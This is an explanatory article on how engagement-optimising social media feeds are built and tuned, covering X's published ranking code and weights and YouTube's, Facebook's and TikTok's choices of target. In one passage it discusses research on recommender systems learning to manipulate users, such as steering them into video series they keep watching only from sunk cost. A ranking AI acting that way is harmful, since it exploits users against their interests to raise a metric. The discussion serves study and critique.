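# How engagement-optimising feeds shape user behaviour: training targets, feedback and unintended effects

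## What a ranked feed is and what engagement means

A feed is the stream of posts or videos that a social platform such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or X shows when someone opens it. Software called a ranking system, or recommender system, selects and orders the items. On the large platforms, it works mainly by predicting how a user will respond to each available item, based on records of what people clicked, watched, liked and replied to. The items with the strongest predicted response go near the top. This method is usually called engagement-based ranking.

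An older kind of feed, the chronological feed, shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Suppose someone follows 300 accounts and opens the app at eight in the evening. A chronological feed starts with posts from 7:59, then 7:58, and their sister's photo from that morning is far down. A ranked feed may put the photo first because this user has often commented on the sister's pictures. Next may come a stranger's video, because people with similar past activity watched it to the end. Two users who follow the same accounts would get the same chronological feed but could get very different ranked feeds.

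### From newest-first to ranked

In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan distinguishes three ways a post can reach people. In the subscription model, it goes to the poster's followers. In the network model, those followers can also reshare it to their own followers, who can do the same. In the algorithmic model, it goes to the users most likely to engage with it, and who follows whom matters little. Nearly all platforms mix these models, but over about two decades the large ones have moved from subscription to networks and then towards algorithms.

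Facebook's News Feed began in 2006 as an algorithmic selection of friends' activity, but by 2009 the company had turned it into a real-time stream, according to Adweek's *Facebook's Latest News Feed Redesign* (2009). Facebook brought selection back in October 2009. Its notice to software developers, *Simplifying the Stream* (2009), announced a News Feed of popular stories, which an algorithm would pick partly by counting likes and comments, and a separate Live Feed of recent stories. The selected view was the default, according to The Next Web's *Facebook launches new homepage feed* (2009). In *Interesting News, Any Time You Visit*, Tonkelowitz (2011) announced a single stream with the most interesting stories at the top, and compared it to the front page of a newspaper that a reader picks up after a week away.

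Twitter, renamed X in July 2023, kept its newest-first feed for longer. Its engineers later explained on the blog of the machine-learning library TensorFlow (2019) that people who followed hundreds or thousands of accounts were missing some of their most important tweets. In February 2016 the company began to offer a block of "best" tweets at the top of the page. Kokalitcheva (2016), in *Twitter’s New Algorithmic Filtering Is Here and Optional*, described it as a choice, with the normal order one refresh away. Saudi Gazette's *What you need to know about Twitter’s algorithmic timeline* reported that the company would switch it on for users within weeks but let them turn it off. In January 2023 Twitter made its algorithmic "For You" tab the default, then reversed the change after two weeks, as Morris (2023) reported in *Twitter reverses course on timeline changes two weeks after implementing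 them*.

Instagram launched in 2010 with a single stream of photos in time order. Adam Mosseri, the company's head, wrote in *Shedding More Light on How Instagram Works* (2021) that by 2016 people were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds, including almost half of those from close connections. In March 2016, *See Posts you Care About First in your Feed* announced that Instagram would reorder the feed and promised that every post would still be there. TikTok, which the Chinese company ByteDance launched the same year, did not start with a chronological feed. Its users spend almost all their time on a page that an algorithm fills.

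The companies said they ranked feeds because users had more posts than they could read, and this was a real problem. Someone who reads a third of a feed will miss most of it in any order, and in a newest-first feed, what they miss depends on when they happen to log in. But this overload explains only why a platform would rank posts, not what it should rank them by.

### Engagement, targets and weights

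Most platforms settled on engagement, meaning recorded user actions such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time. A person who lingers on a holiday photo, likes it and forwards it to a friend has produced three items of engagement. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), an expert report for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, also counts downvotes and the time an item stays on the screen. Engagement therefore includes reactions of disapproval as well as pleasure, and a record that someone commented does not show which they felt. Some writers also count answers to survey questions inside the app. Limiting the term to recorded behaviour has the advantage of keeping what people do separate from what they say.

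A target is the measured quantity that engineers train and tune a ranking system to increase. It can differ from what they actually want. A call centre that pays its staff by the number of calls they finish per hour has made calls per hour its target, though the manager wants customers' problems solved. The same can happen in a feed. Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* describes a system that orders posts by predicting what a user will find most valuable and relevant. Its inputs include what the user has recently followed, liked or engaged with, which may or may not be good evidence of value. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, warn of a potentially large gap between engagement signals and anything worth optimising for. They treat the choice of target as a measurement problem, in which the designer must first define what is valuable and then ask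 how well a given signal captures it.

Most platforms predict several actions at once and give each a weight, a number that sets how much that prediction counts in an item's score. Mosseri names five actions that Instagram looked at most closely in its main feed in 2021: spending a few seconds on a post, commenting, liking, resharing, and tapping the profile photo. The more likely an action is and the more weight it has, the higher the post appears. If engineers raise the weight on comments, posts that people tend to comment on move up and posts that people only like move down, even if users' tastes haven't changed.

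### Why platforms measure behaviour

A company that runs a feed may want revenue, contented users and a decent public reputation, among other things. Narayanan argues that these goals are little help when software has to decide which item to show one person at one moment, because there is no good way to measure how that small decision affects a distant goal. Platforms use engagement instead because, for every item in the feed, they learn within seconds whether the user did anything with it.

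Platforms collect an enormous number of such records. Narayanan estimates that a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, with videos that average 20 seconds and half of them skipped, leaves records on more than half a million videos. Surveys produce far less data, and in 2016 YouTube's researchers gave this reason for training on watches rather than on thumbs-up clicks and questionnaires. Platforms do still survey users, and Instagram asks whether a short video was entertaining or funny. But most users answer few such questions about few items, so a model that has to score every item for every user will rely more on engagement records.

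Advertising gives platforms another reason to optimise for engagement. A platform that sells advertisements earns more when people stay longer, because it can show them more advertisements. It also collects more data as they scroll, which helps it target advertisements better and earn more from their later use. Moehring and colleagues describe this as a self-reinforcing cycle. They add that managers reward product teams for short-term gains in usage, and that investors reward companies that deliver large audiences. Edelson, in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, also traces the design of feeds to business models, and observes that the safest choice is sometimes not the most profitable. Platforms therefore have strong reasons to use engagement whether or not it is a good sign of what people want.

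Economists distinguish between revealed preferences, which are inferred from what people do, and stated preferences, which are what people say they want when asked. Someone who buys crisps every week reveals a preference for crisps, but may say they would rather eat more fruit. In a feed, watching a video to the end reveals a preference, while answering the question "do you want to see more like this?" states one. Both can mislead, because people may click on impulse and regret it, or give a survey answer that makes them look better. *Better Feeds* places user actions on several scales, from impulsive to deliberate and from ambiguous to clear, and predicts that feeds relying on deliberate, clear actions will be closer to users' own aspirations. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) attributes the gap partly to the market, in which platforms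 serve advertisers as well as users, and users have few ways to intervene in the ranking.

### Tests and units

Platforms decide whether to keep a change largely by running A/B tests, in which randomly chosen users get a changed version of the product and the rest do not. For example, a platform might alter one weight for a small share of users and compare the percentage of each group that opens the app on a given day. Because users are assigned at random, a difference between large groups most likely comes from the change.

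A/B tests are better at detecting effects that show up fast. Narayanan notes that a six-month test is too slow for most decisions, and that a platform makes many other changes in that time. If a user enjoys a feed every evening but concludes half a year later that it has done them no good, an ordinary A/B test will not link that conclusion to the feed.

Experiments on feeds measure outcomes as different as minutes of use, anger and warmth towards a political party. To compare them, researchers need a common unit, such as the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely a quantity varies from one case to the next. If marks in a large class average 60 with an SD of 10, an effect of 0.1 SD shifts the average by one mark, which counts as small, and an effect of 0.5 SD shifts it by five, which counts as medium. An average doesn't show how an effect is spread across people. The class average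 rises by one mark if every pupil gains one, and also if a tenth of them gain ten and the others nothing.

### The claim at issue

The central claim about engagement-based ranking is that a system built to raise a number will do whatever raises it, which can include affecting users in ways nobody chose. Training adjusts the system towards outputs that scored well, and the score does not measure why a person clicked or how they felt afterwards. Narayanan's example is online advertisements that show earwax or toenail fungus. He thinks they almost certainly result from optimising click rates, which advertisers have learned to exploit, rather than from malice. Clicks on advertisements are so rare that the software records a success if one person in a thousand taps the picture out of morbid curiosity, and it does not record the disgust of the other 999.

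Training can reward effects on the user in the same way. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) imagine a recommender that steers people into a long video series, which they keep watching because of the time they have already put in, with no real interest in the next episode. If that raises watch time, training favours it. They caution that an incentive exists wherever some behaviour would increase the reward, but a system may not act on it because it lacks the data, training or capacity. Evidence of how real feeds behave is therefore needed to establish how far they act on this incentive.

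A working definition of manipulation is influence on users that the system is rewarded for and that the users did not knowingly accept. The imagined video series would qualify if longer viewing raised the target and viewers did not know that the feed was exploiting their reluctance to stop. People disagree about whether manipulation also requires an intent to manipulate.

### Three different effects

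Public argument about "the algorithm" tends to run together three questions that need different experiments.

- What does using a platform do? To find out, researchers compare people who use it with similar people who stay away, ideally with chance deciding who stays away. The result covers everything that comes with the app: messages from friends, lost sleep, advertisements and the feed.
- What does the platform's ranking do? Here everyone stays on the platform, and some get the ranked feed while others get a different order, usually chronological.
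- What does engagement as the target do? Now both groups need a ranked feed, one ordered by predicted engagement and the other by something else, such as what users say they want to see.

An answer to one of these questions does not carry over to the next. If people feel better after a month away from an app, the cause might be the hours they got back, which a chronological feed could also have taken up. If a ranked feed shows angrier posts than a chronological one, the engagement target might be the cause, but the two feeds often differ in more than their order. X, for instance, draws roughly half of the candidates for its ranked feed from accounts the user doesn't follow. The chronological feed isn't a neutral baseline either, because it favours whoever posts most often, and *Better Feeds* notes that it rewards behaviour close to spam.

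Experiments that isolate the target are the rarest of the three. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) observe that researchers rarely examine which part of the algorithm produces an effect, even in randomised studies of ranking. To do so themselves, they collected the first ten tweets each participant would have seen under Twitter's ranking and the first ten in chronological order. They asked the participant about every tweet, then built another feed from the same tweets based on which ones the participant said they wanted.

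Even a clean experiment of this sort assumes that what happens to one group doesn't affect the other, which is often false on a social platform. If engagement-based ranking has led politicians and publishers to write angrier posts, those posts also reach people with chronological feeds, and a comparison between the two groups will miss that part of the effect.

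## How a feed turns past behaviour into a ranking

An experiment on the engagement target has to change one part of a ranking system and leave the others unchanged. X's published code shows where that part sits. The company released much of its recommendation code in March 2023, when it was still called Twitter, and updated it in September 2025. In January 2026 it released a rewritten system, and PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) quoted X's owner, Elon Musk, promising to repeat the release every four weeks. An update in May added a small trained model that outsiders can run, and another in August added the weights.

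### One request, from start to finish

Suppose the person who follows 300 accounts opens X at eight in the evening. According to a May version of the README file that comes with the code (X, 2026), the software first fetches their recent likes, replies and shares, along with the list of accounts they follow.

It then gathers candidates, which are posts that might appear in the feed. A component called Thunder keeps recent posts from all users in memory and returns those from the 300 followed accounts. A second component, Phoenix Retrieval, finds posts from other accounts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, one writer's AI-assisted reading of the August code, puts the combined pool at a few thousand posts.

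Before ranking, the software attaches details to each post, such as its text, the author's name and the length of any video. It then removes duplicates, old posts, the user's own posts and posts the user has already seen. It also removes posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted, and posts containing words the user has muted. These filters follow fixed rules, so a post containing a muted word is removed however much engagement the model would have predicted for it.

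A model called Phoenix predicts how the user would respond to each remaining post. The software combines these predictions into a score, adjusts it and sorts the posts. In the August code, it keeps the top 50. A last check removes deleted posts, spam, gore and surplus branches of the same conversation, and 35 posts go into the feed. The 15 spares replace any posts the check removes. The software then fits advertisements around the posts, and this can change the order of the posts again.

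The system stores up to 750 scored candidates for three minutes, so someone who refreshes the app straight away may get posts from the same pool without the whole process running again.

### How the system finds posts from strangers

Phoenix Retrieval has to pick a small number of posts out of millions, and running a large model on every one would take too long. X uses a faster method called two-tower retrieval. One neural network, the user tower, turns a user's characteristics and engagement history into a list of numbers called a vector. A second network, the candidate tower, turns each post into a vector of the same length. Training adjusts the networks so that users' vectors end up close to the vectors of the kinds of posts they engage with.

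To compare a user with a post, the software multiplies their two vectors number by number and adds up the results. With vectors of only two numbers, for example, a user at (0.8, 0.6) and a post at (0.6, 0.8) have a similarity of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. A post at (−0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of zero to the same user. The small model that X released in May uses vectors of 256 numbers, and nobody assigns a meaning to any of them.

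The method is fast because the system can compute the posts' vectors in advance, as explained in Mintlify's documentation of the code. When the user opens the app, the system needs only the user's vector to find the nearest posts. Past engagement shapes the feed before X applies any weight, because a post that retrieval misses cannot appear, however highly it would have scored.

### How the model predicts each action

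Phoenix's ranking model is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots. A transformer processes a sequence of items and learns how much weight to give each one when making a prediction. The items are pieces of text in a chatbot, but in X's ranking model they are the user's past actions and the candidate posts. If a candidate post is about baking, the model may give more weight to the recipes the user liked last week than to the football clips. X adapted the software from Grok-1, a language model by its sister company xAI, but the ranking model outputs a set of probabilities instead of text.

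The design also lets the model relate each candidate post to the user's history, but not to the other candidates. A post's predictions therefore don't depend on which other posts the system scores with it, which is one reason the system can store them for three minutes.

The 2023 system made its predictions with a network of about 48 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, according to Shaped's *X's Open Source Algorithm*. The network took in thousands of features, which are facts about the user, the author and the post. X reports that the 2026 system has no hand-designed features and learns what is relevant from sequences of engagement alone. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* points out that this change puts any preference for certain kinds of content inside a trained model, where a reader of the code can't see it.

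### What the model learns from

An impression is one showing of one post to one user. The platform logs the data the system had at that moment and what the user did next, and each logged impression can become a training example. The user's history and the post are the inputs. Each possible action has its own label, which is 1 if the user took that action and 0 otherwise. If the user liked the post and did nothing else, the label for "like" is 1 and all the others are 0.

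Training then adjusts the model to reduce its prediction error, which is commonly measured by logarithmic loss. If the model assigned probability p to an action, the loss is −ln(p) when the user took the action and −ln(1 − p) when the user did not. For a predicted like probability of 0.10, the loss is 2.30 if the user likes the post and 0.11 if they don't. If one in ten of many similar impressions gets a like, the total loss is lowest when the model predicts 0.10 for each. A well-trained model therefore estimates how often similar users take a given action on similar posts.

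Like other engagement records, these labels don't show whether the user was glad to have seen the post. X collects some evidence of displeasure, because it also predicts whether the user will press "not interested", mute, block or report. But someone who regrets half an hour of scrolling may have done none of these things. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X also puts a survey at the twelfth position in some feeds, but survey answers are not among the fifteen predictions in the May README.

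### From predictions to a score

The software multiplies each predicted probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = sum of weight × P(action)

The May README lists eleven actions that signal interest: liking, replying, reposting, quoting, clicking on the post, clicking on the author's profile, watching a video, expanding a photo, sharing, dwelling (staying on the post for a while) and following the author. It also lists four negative actions: pressing "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting. The August code makes about sixty predictions, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*.

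*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) distinguishes between the probabilities and the weights in the formula. The probabilities are forecasts, which can be accurate or inaccurate. The weights express how much the platform values each reaction, so data on users' behaviour cannot show that they are correct. It is mainly the weights that set the engagement target. Because X keeps them in a configuration file, its engineers can change what the feed rewards without retraining the model.

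This example uses illustrative probabilities to show how much a ranking can depend on the weights. For a certain user, the model gives post A a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a reply, and post B a 0.04 chance of a like and a 0.03 chance of a reply. The weight on a like stays at 0.5 while the weight on a reply changes.

| Weight on a reply | Score of post A | Score of post B | Higher in the feed |
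|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5 (Twitter, 2023) | 0.050 + 0.135 = 0.185 | 0.020 + 0.405 = 0.425 | B |
| 5 (X, August 2026) | 0.050 + 0.050 = 0.100 | 0.020 + 0.150 = 0.170 | B |
| 1 (hypothetical) | 0.050 + 0.010 = 0.060 | 0.020 + 0.030 = 0.050 | A |

The order flips when the reply weight falls below 1.5.

Real changes to the weights can have much less effect than this. Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 ranking system, calibrated it on posts about the 2024 US election and swapped in X's 2026 weights. The order of posts hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.995, where 1 means an identical order. In the example, B also stays ahead when the reply weight falls from 13.5 to 5.

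### The published weights

Twitter published its 2023 weights in a README for its ranking model. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists four of them, and helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm* lists two more. A reply counted 27 times as much as a like, and a retweet counted twice as much as a like. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics equated a reply with 27 retweets, which doesn't match these weights.

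The January and May 2026 releases included the formula but not its weights, which X published on 13 August. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"; Antipov, 2026) lists the main weights. In the table, a dash means that these sources give no value.

| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost (retweet) | 1 | 1 |
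| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the author engages with | 75 | – |
| Click on a profile | 12 | – |
| Quote | – | 5 |
| Follow the author | – | 4 |
| Send by direct message | – | 5 |
| Share by copying the link | – | 20 |
| Click on the post | – | 0.4 |
| "Not interested" | – | −43.2 |
| Block the author | – | −31.2 |
| Mute the author | – | −58.8 |
| Report | about −369 | −234 |

The weight for a report multiplies the chance that this particular viewer will report the post. The formula doesn't count reports that other people have already made. On average, a viewer is more than a thousand times less likely to report a post than to like it, so a report needs a large weight to affect the score at all. After the August release, people divided 234 by 0.5 and began to claim, wrongly, that one report cancels 468 likes. X's engineers added a correction to the code the next day.

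Post B scored 0.170 with the August weights. If its chance of being reported is a thousandth of its chance of being liked, or 0.00004, the report term subtracts only about 0.009. If the model instead predicts a 0.001 chance that this viewer will report the post, the term subtracts 0.234, and B falls below zero and below A. B could still rank near the top for a viewer less likely to report it.

X's weights have kept changing. Mick, who follows each release, reported in an early December thread, *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August through three intermediate values to −55.72. The weight on a like rose to 0.708. A study of X's ranking in August 2026 therefore describes somewhat different weights from those in use that December.

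### Adjustments after the sum

Several rules modify the score before the final sorting. The author-diversity rule stops one busy account from filling the feed. In the August code, an author's best-placed post keeps its full score, the second gets 62.5% of its own score, the third about 44% and the fourth about 34%, and the percentage never drops below 25%. If an author has three posts that each score 0.40, their adjusted scores are 0.40, 0.25 and 0.175, so a post by someone else that scores 0.30 comes second instead of fourth.

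Another rule multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow the account it comes from. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found that replies and reposts from followed accounts get the same reduction, so only original posts from followed accounts keep their full score. The software can also lift a post by a little-known author to around fifteenth or sixteenth place, which gives it a chance to collect some engagement. A final step favours variety by holding back posts that closely resemble others in the set.

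According to X's README, the transformer does "all the heavy lifting" and the company has removed most hand-written rules. The remaining rules still affect the order of posts but are not predictions of what the user will do, so they are another difference between X's ranked and chronological feeds.

### Other platforms and newer models

Other large platforms have published less code, but their descriptions show a similar structure. The system that YouTube's engineers described in 2016 also had two stages, in which one network narrowed millions of videos to hundreds and another ranked those by how long the user was likely to watch. Watch time was therefore nearly the whole target, whereas X adds up many actions. Instagram's approach in 2021 was closer to X's, with five actions that it tracked closely.

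The *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026) describes a generative retrieval model that TikTok now uses to find some of the posts it recommends (the model is unrelated to the platform X). In A/B tests, two successive versions raised engagement with "vertical" content, the kind X-Rec was built to find, by a total of about 4.1%. The first version had no significant effect on general engagement. The second raised it by 0.0111%, or about one part in nine thousand, which TikTok's tests were able to detect. The results the report gives for judging the model are measures of engagement, so TikTok can change how it finds posts without changing the target.

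Companies are also starting to use large language models (LLMs) to analyse the content in their feeds. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found that X's September 2025 code could attach thirteen pieces of information from Grok, an LLM, to each post, including whether the post was spam, violent or low quality. Some of this information went to filters and some to the ranking model, though the feature was switched off by default in the public code. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors that the company was "working on merging LLMs with the recommendation systems" behind Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

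This kind of reading can change what counts as engagement. According to Mick, Grok now labels posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks, and X says the ranking does not count predicted replies to a post labelled as reply bait. Even a correct prediction that many people will answer would then add nothing to the post's score. Mick could not confirm that the rule was active, because the last switch that controls it is missing from the public code.

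### What the published code leaves out

Bekavac and Mayer started from the finished feed in the September 2025 code and traced each decision back towards its source. They found thirteen places where running code depends on something X had not released. These included the ranking model and the real values of 30 weights, all of which the public code set to zero. They could identify the actions the system predicted, but not the ones it rewarded. They also found 36 references to settings that only abandoned 2023 code used, and an outsider could easily have mistaken these for part of the live system.

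The August 2026 release, a rewritten system that their audit doesn't cover, filled some of these gaps by adding the weights, the code that trains Phoenix and synthetic data for experiments. X reports that outside researchers trained and ran the model before the release, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). That shows the code works, but it doesn't reproduce X's feed, because the real model learned from the behaviour of X's users. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* makes the general point that data matters much more than code, since two different algorithms trained on the same data will usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets.

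X also withheld the Grok systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules. Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that, according to the company, publishing these systems would help spammers and other bad actors evade them. This may well be true, but outsiders can't check how often the systems make mistakes, even though they help decide which posts strangers can see.

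Live experiments are even harder to see from outside. X can give different groups of users different settings, and the public code contains only the default values. Two people who open the app at the same moment may therefore get feeds built with different weights without knowing it. Researchers can collect and compare those feeds, but they can't trace a difference to a weight unless X tells them which group each person was in.

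## How platforms have chosen the target, and what followed

The configuration file that holds X's weights is only one of the places where people at a company decide what a ranking system optimises for.

### Three levels of choice

Engineers choose the labels that a model learns to predict and the weights that combine the predictions. If the model predicts likes and replies but not regret, engineers cannot account for regret by changing the weights. Managers choose a company metric, such as the number of people who use the app each day, and the company uses A/B tests on that metric to decide which changes to release to everyone.

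In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) draw on a workshop with 18 people from platforms and universities and divide the company metric further by time scale. A launch test usually runs for one or two weeks, a team's goal covers 6 to 12 months, and the whole company watches totals such as revenue and daily users. The claim that a platform "maximises engagement" may be true of its launch tests but not of its model.

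A feed can come to favour engagement even when nobody trains a model to increase it, because the company may choose between versions using a metric such as how often users open the app. Suppose a team trains a model only to predict whether users will say in a survey that a post was worth their time. The team builds two versions that predict the answers equally well. One happens to show more cliffhangers, and in a two-week test its users open the app slightly more often, so the company releases that one. After fifty such rounds, the company has kept many features because they brought people back, and the team may not know which ones.

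Facebook trained one model on a target unrelated to engagement. The company surveyed users about which posts were "bad for the world" and had the model push such posts down. According to Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the first version suppressed objectionable posts, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook deployed a weaker one.

Ranking by predicted engagement does well in these tests. Cunningham and colleagues report that users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed for years saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users, although the ranked feed also used other factors, such as quality scores.

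A test that lasts only a few weeks can also lead a company to the wrong decision, even by its own measure. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and passed that of the comparison group. Facebook removed some quality safeguards for a random group of users and found them more active after a month but less active after two years.

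### YouTube: from clicks to watch time to surveys

In early 2011 the team behind YouTube's recommendations cared most about views, so it trained the system to maximise clicks. Views rose sharply, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, but users were hopping from one video to the next instead of finishing long ones. Cristos Goodrow, who ran the work, later gave the example on YouTube's blog of a tennis fan who clicks on what looks like Wimbledon footage, finds someone in a bedroom talking about the match, then clicks on another video and finds the same thing. The system counted clicks like these as successes even though the videos disappointed the viewer.

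In 2012 YouTube switched its target to watch time, first for suggested videos and then for search. The new target counted the time people spent watching after a video as well as during it. YouTube said at the time that longer viewing was a sign of happier viewers and would bring its partners more revenue. Views immediately fell by 20%, while total viewing time rose.

Some video makers quickly responded by shortening their videos so that viewers would finish a larger share of them, while others made theirs longer to collect more minutes. YouTube told both groups that either tactic could backfire, because the system rewarded a video's contribution to the whole session.

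Critics inside and outside YouTube said that optimising for watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos, Fortune (2019) reported. Goodrow admitted that he had stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube therefore began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Most people never answer, so a model predicts the ratings they would have given. YouTube checks those predictions against some real answers that it keeps out of the training data.

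Ratings can also favour misleading videos, since a viewer may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. YouTube therefore has human evaluators judge whether videos are misleading or harmful, uses a model to extend their judgements to the rest of the site, and demotes videos classed as "borderline" even if viewers rate them highly. After this policy began in 2019, the time US viewers spent watching recommended borderline videos from channels they didn't subscribe to fell by 70%.

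YouTube denies that it ever had much to gain from this material. Goodrow wrote that most viewers did not want it recommended to them, that many advertisers avoided it, and that flat-earth videos got far fewer views on average than videos saying the Earth is round. The difference in views is weak evidence, because views depend on how often the system recommends a video, and YouTube was already demoting flat-earth videos. Mark Zuckerberg described the opposite pattern at Facebook in 2018, in a passage that Cunningham and colleagues quote. He said that posts close to the limit of what the rules allowed got more engagement, even from people who said afterwards that they disliked them.

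### Facebook: "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's users commented, liked and reshared less during 2017, and they had been writing fewer original posts for years. The company feared that people would eventually leave. Its data scientists never fully worked out the cause but suspected the growing amount of professional video, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*).

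In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed would favour interaction with friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for well-being than contact with other people, and said he expected time on the site to fall. He did not mention the decline in engagement. Concern for users' well-being was compatible with concern about engagement. An employee said in an internal training video that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

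The new target was "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* reports, based on the disclosed papers, that the News Feed team had little more than a month to decide how much a comment should count relative to a like. The team surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful. It also used experiments that gave some posts a few extra likes or comments to estimate how much more people would post as a result. The points therefore reflected partly what people valued and partly what kept them posting.

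| Interaction | Points in early 2018 |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook counted a comment as significant if it had at least five different words or similar units of text. It then multiplied the points by 0.5 if the two people only belonged to the same group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers. Between strangers, a significant comment was still worth 9 points, whether it was an insult or a condolence, while a like was worth 0.3.

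Facebook used meaningful social interactions (MSI) both to order the feed and to judge its teams' success. By the company's measures, the switch to MSI mostly worked. The fall in comments slowed and the number of daily users generally rose. In India, however, the new ranking reduced daily use on Android phones, and by September 2018 Facebook had chosen 11 countries to receive a mix with more video.

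Hagey and Horwitz report that users found posts from close connections more meaningful, but in repeated surveys that summer many said the quality of their feeds had dropped. Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were now doing best. One post, about things white people say, had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed had lost traffic and had an interest in complaining. But a Facebook researcher found in November 2018 that links to BuzzFeed articles got more clicks when the comments were more negative, and saw a similar pattern at other popular publishers.

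Political parties complained too. In April 2019 Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said they tried to avoid harsh attacks on opponents but used what worked. Parties in Taiwan and India made similar complaints, and some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on Facebook.

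These accounts come from campaign staff, who may have had reason to blame an algorithm for their own choices, and the Polish figure is an estimate. The accounts are good evidence of what campaigners believed Facebook rewarded, but weaker evidence of how much it changed politics. About fourteen months after the change, the tracking company NewsWhip found divisive topics and angry reactions prominent on the platform, though Nieman Lab cautioned that such content might have risen anyway. Facebook's spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said people would find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook had a team to limit the damage.

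That team traced part of the trouble to "downstream MSI", which ranked a post higher if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. In tests, reducing this boost for political and health posts cut false content, and Facebook made the change in spring 2020. When staff proposed a further reduction, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch it if it materially reduced MSI. In August 2021, after user surveys and criticism over the Capitol riot, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

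### The weight on anger

Facebook had added five reactions to the like button: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that from 2017 each counted as much as five likes, on the theory that choosing an emoji showed stronger feeling. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that this headline singles out anger when Facebook had raised the weight of all five. The objection is fair about Facebook's intentions, but an angry click still raised similar posts in the ranking even if the user meant it to show disapproval, a use Zuckerberg himself had suggested.

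In 2018 Facebook cut the value of all five emoji reactions to four points. The next year its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. Staff proposed lower values for some emojis, but the company was reluctant to rank emotions. One employee called anger a "core human emotion", and another argued that posts that made people angry might be essential to protests against corrupt governments. In 2020 Facebook cut every reaction to 1.5 points, and in September of that year it cut anger to zero and raised love and sad to 2.

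Company researchers found that users afterwards saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were as active as before. Facebook changed other weights at around the same time, so the change to anger's weight may not account for all of the improvement. Users clicked the angry reaction 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes, so even at five points each, angry clicks added up to only about 3% of the points from likes. Any large effect would have come from the posts where angry reactions were concentrated.

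Other corrections were less successful. Facebook sometimes halved the scores of posts it considered harmful. The average score was a few hundred, but a few posts scored as high as a billion, so they stayed at the top even after the cut. In 2020 Facebook reduced the weight on reshares to 1.5 but left the weight on comments far above all the others. Narayanan suspects that this change gave publishers even more reason to provoke arguments, but the disclosed papers don't show whether it did.

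### TikTok's leaked formula

In 2021 a TikTok employee who was disturbed by the app's tendency to push users towards sad videos gave The New York Times an internal guide called "TikTok Algo 101". TikTok confirmed that it was genuine and said it was written to explain the system to non-technical staff, Gizmodo reported. It gave a simplified formula:

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

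*What Makes TikTok Tick* gives a natural reading of the guide's terms. P is the predicted chance of an action, E is the expected viewing time, and V is the value the company puts on each. The structure is the same as X's.

Smith's *How TikTok reads your mind* reports that the guide named four goals: value to the user, long-term value to the user, value to creators and value to the platform. The guide's "ultimate goal" was more daily active users, which TikTok pursued through two measures, whether people came back and how long they stayed. FlowingData's *TikTok algorithms work because of a lot of data* (2021) quotes Julian McAuley, a computer scientist who reviewed the guide, as calling the method "totally reasonable, but traditional stuff". He credited TikTok's success to its enormous volume of data and to users who were happy to watch whatever the app recommended.

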